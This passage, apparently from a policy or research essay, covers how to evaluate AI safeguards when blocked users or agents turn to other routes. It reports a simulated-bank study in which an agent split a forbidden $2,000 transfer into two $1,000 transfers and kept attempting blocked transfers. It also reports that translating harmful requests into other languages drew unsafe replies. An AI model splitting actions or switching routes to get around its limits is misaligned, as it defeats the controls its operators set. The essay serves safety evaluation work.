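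The decision also determines which routes matter. If the company were choosing between two filters that drive away equal numbers of attackers, harm on other models wouldn't affect the comparison, but how often each filter blocks defenders could decide it. The length of the evaluation depends on the decision too. A month is long enough to find out whether a filter breaks a product, but too short to measure harm on other models if attackers need three months to learn a new tool.

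An audit also needs to list what a model might do next when a safety measure blocks it. For an agent, the list might include dividing the action, using a different tool, passing the job to another agent and asking a person to do it. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank that limited transfers to $1,000 and prohibited agents from splitting payments to get around the limit. In one example, an agent given a $2,000 request made two transfers of $1,000.

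Ranking routes by harm is harder than ranking them by frequency, and existing tests give little help. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished more serious from less serious harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they separated the levels. An evaluator who uses such a benchmark will usually have to add severity estimates from incident records or outside experts.

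### A published boundary and a fair comparison

An auditor needs to know where a boundary is to judge whether it is too narrow. Developers could publish a short boundary statement with every claim that a safeguard works. For the invented filter, it might read: "We counted break-ins over one year, including those from split requests, open-weight models and delays to defenders. We did not measure break-ins that used rival chatbots, purchased tools or human help, which we believe add at most 23. More than seven break-ins beyond that would change our decision."

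This would take little extra work, since the developer must choose a boundary anyway. Companies already publish long documents about their models' risks, and some admit particular gaps, as Anthropic did for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Benchmark makers are less forthcoming. Yu and colleagues found that 72 of the 210 benchmarks specified which risks they left out.

Publishing a list of unmeasured routes could help attackers choose one. A company could give the full list to regulators or a government testing body and publish only the categories, with the total harm they might add. But rival chatbots and open-weight models are already well known, so this risk justifies withholding specific techniques, not the whole statement.

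An evaluation also needs results with and without the safeguard, for the same model, tasks and period. OpenAI and AISI already test models without their usual filters, under the containment rules they tightened after the Hugging Face breach. But comparing a model's replies in the two conditions shows only the effect inside the boundary. Measuring the effect on harm in the world requires a comparison involving people who are free to seek help elsewhere.

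*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends three conditions for measuring uplift: people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. It also notes that reports from teams who attack models to find their faults rarely include the first condition. An evaluation of displacement could adapt this design. Volunteers would attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. One group would get the guarded model, another the same model without its filter, and a third neither. All three groups could also use any other AI model they found.

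Suppose 50% of volunteers succeed with the unfiltered model, 40% with the guarded one and 35% with neither. The filter then lowers success by 10 points, and even withholding the model would lower it by only 15. If an earlier test had confined volunteers to the company's model and found a fall from 50% to 10%, the company would have credited its filter with a 40-point reduction. Access to other sources restores 30 of those 40 points, so the displacement rate is 30/40, or 0.75.

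Such trials are slow and expensive, and volunteers with a harmless task may give up sooner than someone planning a crime. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that government AI institutes run a secure register where researchers record their plans before collecting data. The register would stop a company from later dropping a group with inconvenient results, without publishing details that might help an attacker. Companies could save full trials for major decisions and use cheaper tests in between.

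### Attempts beside effects

When a safeguard blocks an action, the count of completed harms falls even if the model keeps trying. Yu, Carroll and Bentley therefore measured attempts as well. They ran their banking tasks in one version of the environment that blocked forbidden transfers and another that allowed them. On tasks that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of scenarios in the blocking version and completed one in 41% of scenarios in the permissive version.

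Yu, Carroll and Bentley interpret the gap as harm that blocking suppressed. The numbers do not quite support this, because the environment blocked nothing in the runs that produced the 41%. The model must have behaved differently in the two versions, perhaps because it responded to failed transfers. The blocking version alone gives a clearer comparison. The attempt rate there was 82%, but a count of completed violations would have been zero, because the environment caught every forbidden transfer by design.

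The study used one simulated task and two open-weight models that are now old, so neither percentage is a guide to current agents. But zero completed violations and an 82% attempt rate warrant different responses. The block works on the actions it recognises, but the attempt rate shows how much depends on it and how often the agent might look for another way if one existed.

Anyone who runs agents could record both attempts and effects, since a system has to detect an action before blocking it. The most useful report would separate attempts that the safeguard stopped, attempts that got past it, and harm that occurred through another route after a block. Attempts should not replace effects as the measure, because an agent that retries the same blocked transfer ten times has not caused ten times the harm, and a company judged only on attempts might make its detector less sensitive.

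### Following harm across services

A company can study displacement by introducing a safeguard in stages. If it randomly chooses which regions get a filter first, the regions still waiting act as a control. Random selection avoids a weakness of the studies of age checks on pornography sites, where legislatures chose when the checks took effect. The company would also need to measure what happens on other services in each region, for example with browsing data shared by volunteers.

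The regions have to be far enough apart in practice, as the distance bands in Bogotá were meant to ensure. People who can switch their apparent location in a few seconds will make the comparison less clear. Staging also leaves the last regions unprotected for longer, so it suits safeguards against spam or low-value fraud better than safeguards against weapons. Governments could phase in a rule the same way, though they would have to explain why some people get its protection later.

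Companies already release many features gradually, but there appear to be no published measurements of how such releases affect misuse on other companies' services.

Two providers could directly measure some of the movement of refused requests between them by comparing their records. Suppose one provider refuses 1,000 requests, and in 240 cases a closely matching request reaches the second provider within a day. Some people would have asked both anyway. If 1,000 comparable requests that the first provider answered produce 40 matches, the refusals account for about 200 of the 240. So at least a fifth of the refused requests moved, and more did if people also went to services outside the comparison or completely rewrote their requests.

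Neither company would need to see the other's customer list. Cryptographic methods can count the overlap between two lists without revealing the rest, or an independent body could match them and publish only totals. But users may not expect anyone to compare their questions across companies, and competitors who exchange data need to be careful to comply with competition law. Current arrangements, such as Anthropic's sharing of intelligence about particular cases, are narrower and do not produce a displacement rate.

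### Reviewers who can leave the scope

All of these methods can miss a harm that nobody thought to list. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automated testing makes this problem easier to overlook. Programs now find more faults than people do on standard benchmarks, and at lower cost, but they search only for harms that somebody has already listed, so more searching won't reveal that the list is incomplete.

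Gaikwad gives precedents from other fields in which tests were sound for the people and problems they covered but missed failures outside that scope. Academic cryptographers spent years checking the mathematics of secure systems, but Ross Anderson studied cash machine fraud in 1993 and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

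Gaikwad checked whether the same thing happens in AI testing by giving Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests from a standard English benchmark, both in English and translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies to the 75 English requests, so an English-only evaluation would have given it a perfect score, but it gave 35 unsafe replies (9.3%) to the 375 translated requests.

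This is a coverage gap, since nothing suggests that safety training in English made the model worse in Yoruba. The test is also small, and its 375 requests are the same 75 in five translations, so they are not fully independent. Another AI model labelled the replies, and no native speaker checked them. The experiment supports Gaikwad's more modest point that a useful check outside the usual boundary can require few resources, because it took about two hours on a laptop.

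An outside reviewer needs permission to test what the developer's plan leaves out, including other languages, tools and kinds of user. The reviewer also needs to be free to follow a problem into other systems if their owners agree. Gaikwad recommends reviewers whose circumstances differ from the developers', with steady funding and a permanent requirement to include them. Waiting for reports of real harm is a poor substitute, because incident databases rely heavily on English-language news.

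Some outside review exists in 2026. AISI tests models before release, and OpenAI let reviewers from METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face breach. That review came only after the harm, whereas a regular audit would come earlier and let reviewers choose at least some of the tests. They could publish the scope the developer proposed, what they added, and any access requests the developer refused.

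Developers have fair reasons to limit what reviewers do, since reviewers could expose customers' data or, as the summer's incidents showed, damage other people's systems. Reviewers can still be free to propose any test, as long as they run the dangerous ones in a sealed environment rather than on the open internet.

### Objections to a wider boundary

An evaluation boundary can always be widened, because no evaluator can follow every consequence of a safety measure. Someone who loses access to a chatbot may move to another site or take up a hobby. Under the stopping rule, evaluators stop adding measurements when another one couldn't change the decision. Applying the rule still takes judgement, and a company that wants to keep its filter may choose low ranges for the routes it hasn't measured. If it publishes those ranges, critics can at least dispute them.

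Small developers could also struggle to pay for this work. A company with a few thousand users should not have to track misuse across the industry before it adds a filter. It can use estimates of displacement from larger studies and focus on routes it controls. Governments or industry groups would be better placed to fund measurements that many companies could use, such as how often popular open-weight models answer requests that hosted models refuse.

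A company may also object that it can't be held responsible for what its rivals' models do. This is a reasonable point about blame, since the rival decides whether to answer a request and the user decides what to do with the answer. But the company still has to choose a safeguard, and its choice affects how many people leave. If one filter refuses 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one and another refuses only 10 harmless ones, the first gives far more people a reason to find a less guarded service. Measuring harm elsewhere helps the company choose between the filters without making it responsible for everything a rival does.

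The objection is stronger against a regulator that would fine a company for displaced harm. Fines would punish the most careful companies, since a service with no safeguards displaces nothing. Regulators would do better to use displacement figures to decide which services a rule should cover. They can also require information from several companies at once, which no single provider can do.

Perhaps the greatest danger is that displacement becomes an excuse to do nothing. A company could point to any substitute and claim that its own safeguard is useless, much as marginal-risk clauses let developers cite their rivals. The evidence rarely supports that claim. In the invented case with a quotient of −0.375, the filter still prevented 25 of the guarded model's original 100 cases after subtracting the rise elsewhere. Most of the crime research also found that displacement was smaller than the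 gain.

Bogotá and Parler show that this doesn't hold in every case. Both sides should therefore provide the same quality of evidence. A developer that credits its filter with a 40% fall in misuse should also report what happened on likely substitutes. A developer that drops a filter because "people will just go elsewhere" should show how many did, what they got there and how much harm followed.
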